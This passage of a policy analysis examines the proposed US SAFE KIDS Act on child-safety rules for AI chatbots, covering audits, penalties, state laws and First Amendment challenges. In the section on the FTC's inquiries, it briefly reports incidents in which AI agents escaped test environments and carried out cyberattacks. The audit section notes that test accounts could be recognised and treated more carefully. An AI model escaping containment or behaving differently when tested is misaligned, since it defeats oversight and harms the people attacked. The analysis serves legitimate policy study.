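3. The auditor examines whether the provider assessed its risks properly and adopted proportionate safeguards.
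4. The auditor tests the chatbot's replies through controlled accounts. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the safeguards fail.
5. The auditor checks compliance with the rest of the Act, including the parental settings, data handling and crisis protocol.
6. The provider sends a report to the FTC within 90 days of the audit's completion.
7. Within another 90 days, the provider publishes a summary, and the FTC adds a high-level summary to a public registry.

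If a provider finished its first audit a year after the Act took effect and used all the time allowed, parents would see the summary 725 days, or almost two years, after enactment.

Controlled accounts protect privacy, since the auditor never has to read a real child's messages. But they can't show how many real teenage users a company's age software mistakes for adults. For that, the auditor would need the company's aggregated data, which the bill lets auditors use. A company that could recognise the test accounts might also treat them more carefully than ordinary ones, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. The bill doesn't require accounts that the company can't identify, though the FTC's standards could.

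Finding no failures in an audit also doesn't rule out many failures in actual use. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 conversations of one type can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If children start a million such conversations a month, a rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 10,000 failures.

The bill doesn't expressly give auditors the right to see a company's internal documents, though the FTC could add that right through its audit procedures. Adam's Law expressly grants it but lets the company impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises and limiting the notes they take.

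No provider could pass or fail the audit, because the report must contain the main observations, areas for improvement and recommendations, but no overall verdict. The provider wouldn't have to follow the recommendations, but the FTC could use a damaging report as evidence that the provider had broken the Act's other rules. The provider files the report, and the bill doesn't expressly require the auditor to write it. But the FTC could question the auditor directly, and a provider that knowingly filed false information would risk a penalty.

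### Who would see the results

The full report would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although the FTC could share it with other government agencies for law enforcement. In the published summary, a provider could black out trade secrets, personal information, security details and anything covered by "a third party's confidentiality obligations". This last exception could be broad. For example, a small study app could withhold findings about the model it licenses if its contract with the supplier made them confidential.

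The FTC would have to give qualified researchers, on request, the testing methods, industry-wide statistics, anonymised case studies and data on which safeguards work. It could also let them study anonymised audit data, on condition that they publish their findings and don't identify any provider. Researchers might learn, for example, that spoken reminders work better than written ones across the industry, but they couldn't use the data to tell parents which chatbot did worst. Parents would have to rely on the companies' summaries and the FTC's registry.

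### Paying an independent auditor

An auditor would qualify only if it had received no "funding or other source of compensation or gift" in the past three years from any chatbot provider, including those it does not audit. This rule would probably exclude the large accounting firms, which sell services to companies such as Google and Microsoft. It would also exclude the Youth AI Safety Institute if its recent funders include makers of chatbots. Free use of a model might count as a gift, which would disqualify a university laboratory that had accepted it.

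The rule also makes it unclear how anyone could pay the auditor. The provider must pay for the audit, but the auditor can't take money from a provider while conducting it. Billing after the audit would satisfy the wording the first time, but that payment would disqualify the auditor from auditing any provider for the next three years, including the same company a year later.

If an audit took four months and the auditor collected its fee at the end, it could start a new audit only every 40 months. A hundred providers would then need about 333 auditors, or 67 if each auditor took on five companies at once and billed them all afterwards. There would probably be more than a hundred providers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of an early version of SB 1119 cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide, and the federal bill covers far more than companion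 chatbots.

A court might decide that the ban doesn't cover the audit fee, because Congress probably wouldn't require companies to buy an annual audit that no auditor could sell the same company twice. But "compensation" is an odd word to use if the sponsors meant to exclude payment for the audit. An auditor would also have to give the FTC its certificate before any court had ruled on the question.

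The sponsors have good reason to worry about who pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random selection of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the result doesn't show how much the payment method mattered.

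Congress could copy that arrangement by having providers pay into a fund that the FTC would use to hire auditors. The FTC would then pay the auditors, which would satisfy both the three-year rule and the ban on payment during the audit. The bill doesn't set up such a fund.

A smaller fix would exempt audit fees and ban other payments. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, similarly lets platforms pay their auditors, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous year. California's legislators put a similar rule on fees in one version of Adam's Law, but it would have applied only if a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, failed. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, so California will instead rely on a state registry of auditors with its own standards for independence,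 transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

### Missing standards and substitute audits

The FTC would have to write standards for auditors, principles for their methods, rules for red-teaming and procedures for checking compliance, but the bill sets no deadline. Until the FTC wrote the standards, no auditor could meet them, and the FTC would have difficulty punishing a provider for lacking a valid audit. An early version of SB 1119 gave California's attorney general until 1 January 2028 to write similar rules.

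Under California's final timetable, the state must set up its registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't carry out audits of this type, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first child safety audits of existing chatbots are due by the same day, so a company that waits until the last month may find few registered auditors.

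Under the SAFE KIDS Act, a provider could avoid waiting for the FTC's standards by using a substitute. It would count as compliant with the whole audit section if it had, to the FTC's satisfaction, carried out an audit under a comparable foreign, federal or state law, a guidance document or an independent certification. Adam's Law is the obvious candidate, but its audit is weaker in several ways:

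| | SAFE KIDS Act | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Small companies | No exemption | Exempt until 2032 if revenue is under $500 million |
| Full report | Goes to the FTC every time | Goes to the attorney general only on request, "for cause" |
| New features | No extra audit | Extra audit if a substantial change increases the risk to children |

Earlier versions of California's bill were closer to the federal plan. They required every audit report to go to the attorney general, and some also required a yearly public report (CalMatters, 2026).

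If the FTC accepted the California audit as a substitute, a provider might avoid the yearly schedule, the three-year rule on auditors' income and the duty to send the FTC a report, because a substitute audit satisfies the whole section. The FTC could require the full report before accepting an audit. Without that requirement, providers might usually choose the California audit, especially while there were no federal standards and nobody knew how to pay a federal auditor.

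Still, accepting another government's audit makes sense. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 partly because it feared a patchwork of standards, and auditing the same chatbot twice would waste money. Cost matters most to small companies. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1119, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. The final law's revenue threshold addresses much of that complaint, and Congress could adopt a similar threshold, perhaps with an exception for small companies whose apps many children use.

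### What audits elsewhere have achieved

Newsom's office calls California's child safety audits the first that any state has required, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). These audits have not produced any results yet, so the best available evidence comes from audits of other technology.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in hiring decisions. Each employer judges whether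 its own tools do, and outsiders can't check that judgment.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The SAFE KIDS Act could have the same problem. Its definition of a chatbot is broad, but a company could privately decide that its product gives only "contextualized replies" and skip the audit. The bill doesn't require providers to register, so the FTC wouldn't have a list of the companies that had to send it a report. Congress could fix this cheaply by requiring every company that relies on an exclusion to file a one-page explanation.

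The European Union avoids this problem by naming the companies it covers. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for a yearly audit. The companies published the first large group of audit reports in November 2024. Unlike the SAFE KIDS Act, the EU law requires auditors to give an opinion on compliance and companies to explain within a month what they will do about any recommendations.

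The European reports were less useful on contested questions. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the ones on which the public most needed an independent opinion. An American auditor might be just as cautious about a chatbot maker facing wrongful-death suits, unless the FTC's standards required a conclusion.

### Reporting incidents

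Between annual audits, parents, teachers, researchers, employees and others could report risks to children through a channel that every provider would have to set up. The FTC would have its own channel and would have to publish standards for what counts as a reportable incident. These would have to include content that promotes a covered harm, sexually explicit content aimed at children, deceptive or manipulative replies that break the Act, and serious failures of age checks or parental settings. For example, a parent could report to the FTC that they received no alert after their child explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts.

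The provider wouldn't have to answer a report, investigate it or pass it to the FTC. It also wouldn't have to report incidents it discovered itself, even a death. It would have to hand over reports only to law enforcement, and only on request. The bill doesn't require a warrant, although a parent's report may include a child's private messages.

Adam's Law does more to preserve evidence. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, where practicable, notify a parent. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but other parents might be unable to unlock their child's phone or might find the conversations deleted. Congress could add a similar duty to the bill, along with a deadline for reporting a death to the FTC.

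### Protecting employees who raise concerns

Employees may know about dangers that parents and auditors cannot see, such as a safeguard that managers removed to meet a launch date. The bill would bar providers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing employees and contractors for giving information about a child safety incident to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with it, the FTC or Congress.

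That list doesn't include the auditor, so an engineer who told the auditor that the company gave test accounts special treatment might have no protection unless the engineer also told the FTC. It also omits state attorneys general, although several are suing OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "child safety incident," so an employee who revealed that the company had misled its auditor might have to show that the deception counts as one.

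The larger problem is that the bill doesn't create a remedy for an employee whose company retaliates. It bars anyone from signing away the "rights and remedies" in this part of the Act, including through an agreement to go to arbitration first. The clause closely resembles one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on corporate fraud. That law also lets a dismissed employee complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department takes too long, and get the job back with lost pay. The SAFE KIDS Act copies much of the ban but leaves out those provisions.

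The FTC could still sue the company for breaking the Act, and might persuade a judge to order the company to rehire the employee. But the FTC has little experience with employment disputes, and the employee couldn't force it to bring a case. Some dismissed employees could sue under state law, since many states forbid dismissals that violate an established public policy. An engineer deciding whether to report a danger would have to guess whether her state's courts would protect her.

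## Penalties, state laws and challenges in court

Only the FTC could sue under the SAFE KIDS Act. Section 8 would let the agency use its existing powers over unfair or deceptive business practices, along with new penalties that grow with the number of users. State attorneys general and families would have to rely on other laws, many of which section 9 would leave in place. Companies could challenge the Act in court because much of it restricts what a chatbot may write.

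### How the FTC would bring a case

The FTC generally can't seek a civil penalty the first time a company does something unfair or deceptive. It has to get an order telling the company to stop, and can seek a penalty only if the company disobeys. But the FTC can seek a penalty for a first offence if the company broke a formal FTC rule, and Section 8 would treat every violation of the Act as a breach of such a rule.

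The FTC's staff would start by demanding documents and testimony. If the commissioners then voted to seek a penalty, they would have to offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it before the FTC can go to court itself. The court could also order the company to change its chatbot, which might matter more to a large company than the penalty because such orders can bind it for many years.

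The FTC's powers don't cover most nonprofits, and section 8 gives it only the "same jurisdiction" it has now. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers an AI tutor called Khanmigo, would probably count as a provider with all the Act's duties, but the FTC would have no clear way to enforce them.

### What a missing safeguard would cost

A company that failed to "implement or maintain" a required safeguard would owe $1,000 "per violation per user". For example, if a companion app had 200,000 child users and never told any of them that they were talking to an AI system, the company would owe $200 million. If the app also had no crisis procedure, the total would be $400 million.

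The sponsors' summary on the U.S. Senate website describes penalties of "up to" $1,000 and "up to" $10,000, but the bill's text sets each penalty "in an amount of" that sum, with no provision for a lower one. The difference matters most to small companies. If a four-person firm whose study app has 20,000 pupils broke the law through an honest misunderstanding, a judge could fine it $50,000 under the summary, but the penalty would be $20 million under the text. A judge might reduce a ruinous fine under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, and the FTC could settle for less, but adding "up to" to the bill would be simpler.

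The bill also leaves open whose use counts toward the penalty. It defines a user as anyone who accesses the chatbot, and the penalty clause doesn't mention children. Suppose the companion app also has 1.8 million adult users, 300,000 of whom it hasn't verified as adults.

| Users who count | Number | Penalty for one missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 200,000 | $200 million |
| Children and unverified adults | 500,000 | $500 million |
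| Everyone | 2,000,000 | $2 billion |

The middle reading fits the text best. Section 3 requires a provider to treat unverified users as children for all the Act's "restrictions, protections, and requirements", so the app owed the notice to the 300,000 unverified adults too, but not to verified adults. The company could reply that the bill defines a child as someone under 18, and that fining it over adults who were never at risk protects nobody. If the FTC adopted the middle reading, companies would have another reason to press adults for proof of age.

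It is also unclear what counts as one violation. The words "failure to implement" suggest a single violation for each missing safeguard, however long it is missing. But the FTC's existing law counts each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. If a court applied that rule here, 30 days without the notice would bring $6 billion in penalties for the children alone.

The $10,000 penalty covers willful violations of the clause on sexual exploitation and the willful submission of materially false or misleading information. In civil cases, courts often read "willful" to include reckless disregard of the law, so the penalty might apply to nearly every breach of the sexual exploitation clause. A company that lies in its audit report deceives the FTC rather than its users, so it's hard to know which users to count. Counting all 200,000 children would produce a $2 billion penalty, while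 treating the lie as a single violation might produce a penalty of only $10,000, a trivial amount for a large company.

These sums are in addition to the FTC's ordinary penalties for breaking a rule, which in 2025 were at most $53,088 per violation. If a court counted one violation per child, the ordinary maximum for the companion app would be about $10.6 billion, far more than the bill's own penalty. But to win ordinary penalties, the FTC must show that the company knew, or clearly should have known, that it was breaking the rule, and the court must consider the company's ability to pay. Neither requirement applies to the new $1,000 penalty. Breaches that don't involve a safeguard, such as selling a child's data, might lead only to the ordinary penalties.

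Actual penalties are usually much smaller than these maximums. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that Disney agreed to pay $10 million over children's data collected from videos on YouTube. Apitor, which makes toy robots, agreed to a $500,000 penalty over children's location data, but the FTC suspended the penalty because the company couldn't pay. The high maximums mainly strengthen the FTC's position in settlement negotiations.

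### Attorneys general and families

The bill doesn't let state attorneys general enforce it, although Congress gave them the power to enforce COPPA in 1998. The House KIDS Act would let them enforce all its provisions, according to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Representative Guthrie's office. Leaving them out of the Senate bill matters because states have been more willing than the FTC to take chatbot companies to court. Nine states have sued OpenAI since June 2026.

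Only the FTC could enforce the Act's penalties. Families couldn't sue under the bill, but they could still bring a wrongful-death claim like the Raines'. In many states, a plaintiff can use a company's breach of a safety law such as the Act as evidence of negligence. California's unfair competition law also lets the state's attorney general and people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws, including federal ones.

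Complying with the Act would not by itself be a defence in court, so if a child died, the family's case would continue even if the provider had passed every part of its audit. Compliance could still help a company persuade a jury that it had been careful. Companies would understandably prefer a safe harbour in return for paying for yearly audits, but this would let a company set a weak standard and then rely on it in court, because the bill leaves many standards to the provider, such as how often its crisis detector may fail.

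### The FTC's capacity and its chatbot inquiries

The FTC enforces or administers more than 80 laws. Its 2027 budget request includes 583 consumer protection positions, of which 71 are for privacy and identity protection, the area closest to the bill's subject. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency filed 40 complaints in federal court, and courts imposed more than $1 billion in civil penalties in 14 judgments. Nearly all of that money probably came from one settlement with Amazon.

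Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 positions for the whole FTC in 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The FTC has requested $426.7 million and 1,183 positions for 2027. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase partly to pay for expensive lawsuits.

The SAFE KIDS Act provides no money for the FTC's new work on audits and incident reports. The agency already receives more than 72,000 inquiries and reports a week, so it could easily miss one about a dangerous chatbot among complaints about robocalls. Its present staff could manage to read a hundred or so audit reports a year, but not to sue several of the world's richest companies at once.

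The FTC opened a study of companion chatbots in September 2025, under a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use what people tell their chatbots. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that the companies had 45 days to answer.

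The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. That isn't unusual, since its study of companies that manage prescription drug benefits began in 2022 and didn't produce its first interim report until July 2024. The answers could fill some of the largest gaps in the evidence for the bill, including how often safeguards fail in real conversations.

The FTC began a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links it to wider concerns about AI safety, including incidents in which the two companies' AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) describes the subpoenas that followed as part of an inquiry into possible consumer harm. The investigation shows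 that the FTC is willing to use its powers against leading AI companies, but children do not seem to be its main subject.

### The state laws that section 9 would spare

Legislators in 37 states considered about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The state laws already in force are narrower than the SAFE KIDS Act, but some give users rights that the federal bill doesn't.

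| Law | Products | Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE KIDS Act (proposed) | Nearly all conversational AI | Every 30 minutes, for children | FTC |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Every three hours, for known minors | Injured users |
| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots | Every three hours, for everyone | Attorney general |
| Utah's HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Before use, and again after a week away | State consumer protection agency |

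California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. It also lets injured users claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that these users don't have to wait for a regulator to act. Adam's Law will add child safety audits.

Utah's law, passed in 2025, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. It restricts advertising during conversations and bars companies from selling users' health information. The law would usually not cover an ordinary companion app.

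Section 9 of the SAFE KIDS Act would preserve any state law "at least as protective of users" as the federal one. The bill doesn't specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual rules. California's SB 243 has a weaker reminder requirement than the federal bill but a stronger right to sue. A court comparing whole laws would have to decide which difference mattered more, while a court comparing individual rules could keep SB 243's right to sue and set aside its three-hour reminder.

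Section 9 protects stronger state laws, but weaker ones would usually survive too, because the bill doesn't expressly cancel them. Without an express instruction, courts normally set aside a state law only if companies can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal one. A company that reminded children every 30 minutes, for example, would also satisfy California's three-hour rule.

The federal limits on crisis data could conflict with Adam's Law, which makes companies keep records after a child's death. A company might argue that the limits stop it from keeping those records for later investigators. Section 9 would probably preserve California's rule because the rule protects users, but Congress could remove the doubt by allowing companies to keep evidence.

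### A national rule or a federal minimum

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far treated child safety as a special case, at least on paper. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, but not lawful state protections for children. An executive order can't cancel a state law without action by Congress or the courts.

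The argument for a single national rule is mainly about cost. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. A chatbot works the same way in Utah and California, and a small company can't easily maintain a different reminder schedule, crisis procedure and audit for each state. A child's protection also shouldn't depend on which state the family lives in.

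A federal minimum would extend the federal protections to every child, including in states whose laws exempt chatbots built into other products. But companies would still have to follow any stronger state rules. The bill reduces some duplication by letting the FTC accept comparable state age checks and audits.

Supporters of a federal minimum can also argue that states correct mistakes faster than Congress. California passed SB 243 in 2025 and added audits a year later, while Congress has barely changed COPPA since 1998. Some of the bill's rules, such as the half-hourly reminder, rest on weak evidence, and different state rules would let researchers compare approaches. A single national rule would make more sense if there were better evidence about which safeguards work and if states could help enforce it. At present, a law that overrode state laws and relied only on the FTC for enforcement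 would probably lead to fewer cases against chatbot companies.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech without a good enough reason. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. Few laws pass this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the aim must be important and the law must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If a law does not restrict speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it.

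Much of section 4 therefore depends on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. A company can argue that it expresses choices through training and instructions, much as a newspaper does through editing. It can also cite its users' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. The opposing argument is that speech requires someone who means to say something, and that nobody at the company intends or even sees a particular reply.

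Character.AI claimed First Amendment protection in the Garcia case. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to treat its chatbots' output as speech at that early stage, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. The case settled before she could fully decide whether the output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had similarly questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

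In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI filed a lawsuit challenging Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. Masnick, who writes about technology law for Techdirt, thinks the tools are harmful but the law is far too broad. A ruling could help show how courts treat AI output, although the case concerns images rather than conversation.

The companies' strongest argument is probably that users have a right to receive information. A teenager who asks a chatbot about Hiroshima has that right, and it would be odd if she lost it because software assembled the answer. Courts will therefore probably give chatbot replies some First Amendment protection, even if they never decide who is speaking.

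### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see that material and checking ages was an ordinary way to keep them from it. Adults could still see it after proving their age.

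Section 3 covers far more than sexual material. A chatbot would have to estimate a user's age even if they only wanted help with algebra, which minors have a right to receive. But the Texas law shut out anyone who wouldn't prove their age, while the SAFE KIDS Act would still give those users the child version of the chatbot.

Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Paxton* applies. Most of the recent decisions are preliminary, meaning a judge has predicted who will win and decided whether to block the law while the case continues.

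Several judges have blocked broad age checks. In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman stopped a Texas law that required people to verify their age before downloading apps, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) reports. He compared the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed the same day. An industry group had brought one of the two suits, according to the National Law Review, and students had brought the other to defend minors' right to speech. In April 2026, another judge blocked Arkansas's Act 900, which would require social media platforms to regulate minors' access, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026).

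Other courts have sided with the states. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The order didn't settle whether the law was valid, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it probably wasn't. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its law on minors and social media. In Masnick and Gellis, Masnick criticizes the court for relying on selective stories of harm and sees the decision as evidence that courts are extending *Paxton* well beyond pornography.

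Section 3 would probably have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge if courts read it as requiring only an estimate of age. If they read it as requiring a check of every adult's documents, it would look much more like the Texas app store law, so the FTC could strengthen the Act's position in court by ruling out that reading.

### Limits on lawful content

The bans on lawful but harmful content look the most vulnerable to a court challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states can't create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. The SAFE KIDS Act's ban on "graphic violence" has almost the same problem, and its vagueness makes it harder to defend. The ban on encouraging activities that are lawful for adults but risky for children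 is vulnerable for the same reason.

A ruling on Arkansas's Act 901 suggests how a court might treat the rest of the list. The law let parents sue a social media company if content on its site was linked to a child's eating disorder, suicide attempt or addiction to its feeds, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025). Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it in December 2025. He found that it covered a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it could legitimately restrict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The federal bill is narrower in one useful respect, because most of its bans require encouragement or instruction rather than just a link to harm.

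Even a ban on encouraging suicide could be struck down. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court ruled in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had urged people in online chats to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a state law that banned "encouraging" or "advising" suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. However, that law protected people of all ages, and the government has a stronger reason to protect a suicidal 14-year-old. The SAFE KIDS Act also targets a commercial product whose maker knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. A court would probably uphold this ban, especially in a case like the one the Raines allege.

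Court rulings on the manipulation rules are harder to predict. A ban on chatbots begging a child not to leave restricts particular words, but it resembles consumer protection rules against high-pressure selling. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), issued in California on 5 August 2026, helps the sponsors a little. It left in place the state's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged. Those limits concern how a platform selects posts for a child, so the decision gives more support to a rule on dependence the closer that rule comes to regulating a product's design.

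### Compelled notices and reports

The government can usually require a business to state plain, undisputed facts about its product, and the notice that a chatbot is an AI system fits that description well. The requirement to repeat the notice every half hour looks more vulnerable to a challenge, since even a factual notice can be unduly burdensome.

Warnings about disputed health effects may be harder to defend in court than notices of undisputed fact. In November 2025, Judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies tell minors how using their platforms affects health. Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025) reports that the notice would probably fail strict scrutiny. Minnesota requires mental health warnings when people log in to social media, and NetChoice argues that this turns companies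 into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. If Congress or the FTC changed the AI notice into a warning that chatbots cause loneliness, companies would have to state a disputed claim instead of an undisputed fact.

The risk assessment and child safety policy are more vulnerable to a court challenge than they appear. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, kept a block on a state law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about controversial speech. The SAFE KIDS Act would require providers to identify and publish "any child safety risk", including some that arise from lawful content. Congress could make a successful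 challenge less likely by focusing the assessment on product features and measured failures, such as a crisis detector that misses explicit disclosures.

### The provisions most likely to survive

The bans on child sexual abuse material and obscenity are the least likely to be struck down, because the First Amendment doesn't protect either. The ban on sexually explicit conversations with children is nearly as safe, since the Supreme Court has long let governments keep some sexual material from minors that adults may see. That ban would be harder to defend if a court read it as covering verified adults too.

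Parental settings also look fairly secure against legal challenge. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked the age verification and parental consent rules in a Nebraska social media law but left in place its requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act's settings reveal less to parents than that dashboard does. They also leave limits on use to each family, whereas a Virginia law set a default limit of one hour a day on each social media platform for children under 16. A court blocked that law in February 2026, according to Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*.

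The limits on selling children's data are close to COPPA's, which have been in force for 25 years. The ban on all advertising to children is legally riskier. In 2001, the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools because it restricted too much communication with adults. The federal bill would block advertising even for lawful products such as running shoes, and would also block it for adults whose age a provider hadn't verified. A ban limited to personalised advertising would be easier to defend.

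If a court struck down one part of the Act, section 10 would keep the rest in force. That works well for separate rules such as the ban on graphic violence, but losing section 3 would do more damage because providers would no longer have to estimate anyone's age or treat unverified users as children. They would still have to give children the Act's other protections, but a company could claim that it didn't know a user was a child, and the FTC would have to prove otherwise.

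## What Congress took from the bill and how rival bills differ

The SAFE KIDS Act has not had a vote of its own. On 5 August 2026, six weeks after Curtis and Schiff introduced the act, the Senate Commerce Committee marked up five other bills on children's online safety. Two of them, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, would regulate chatbots. Curtis's office says the CHATBOT Act includes four provisions taken from the SAFE KIDS Act, and the Youth AI Privacy Act advances three more of that act's priorities.

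### From the GUARD Act to the August markup

Congress already had several chatbot bills when the SAFE KIDS Act appeared. Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) in March 2026. On 28 April, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) with Curtis, Schiff and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

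Two days later, the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0. Cruz and Schiff both sit on that committee, so within a week they had backed both the CHATBOT Act, which would let teenagers use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, and the GUARD Act, which would ban teenagers from using them. Schiff had called the CHATBOT Act "a first step", and the SAFE KIDS Act followed in June.

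The House worked on a much larger package, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), led by Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs its Energy and Commerce Committee. The March version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), began with age checks for sexual material, followed by rules for online platforms. In June, House negotiators agreed on changes meant to address Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House passed the package 267 to 117 on 29 June.

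The main dispute with the Senate remained after that vote, and it concerns social media more than chatbots. Many senators want platforms to have a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The House bill does not impose one, as Birnbaum (2026) explains in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. A week before the House vote, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

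The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists the results of the August markup. Senators approved four bills by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. These were the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill on AI toys, and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which contains the duty of care. The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornography websites check ages. The vote was 15 to 13 in favor, on party lines, but the committee must vote again because too few senators attended in person.

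### Seven provisions and their new wording

| SAFE KIDS Act | Where it reappears | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice every 30 minutes | CHATBOT Act | "Regular" notices |
| No encouragement of suicide or self-harm | CHATBOT Act | Covers material help with suicide |
| No sexually explicit content | CHATBOT Act | Covers obscene material |
| Crisis referral, and notice to a linked parent | CHATBOT Act | Applies when a minor asks about committing suicide |
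| No advertising to children | Youth AI Privacy Act | Applies only if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Limits on the sale and sharing of data | Youth AI Privacy Act | Adds bans on profiling and AI training |
| Protection for employees who report problems | Youth AI Privacy Act | Covers reports to anyone, but only about breaches of that Act |

Curtis's office says the CHATBOT Act would prohibit companies from materially helping a minor plan or attempt suicide and from giving minors obscene material. But Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee says companies would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent these things, both in its summary of the markup and in *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

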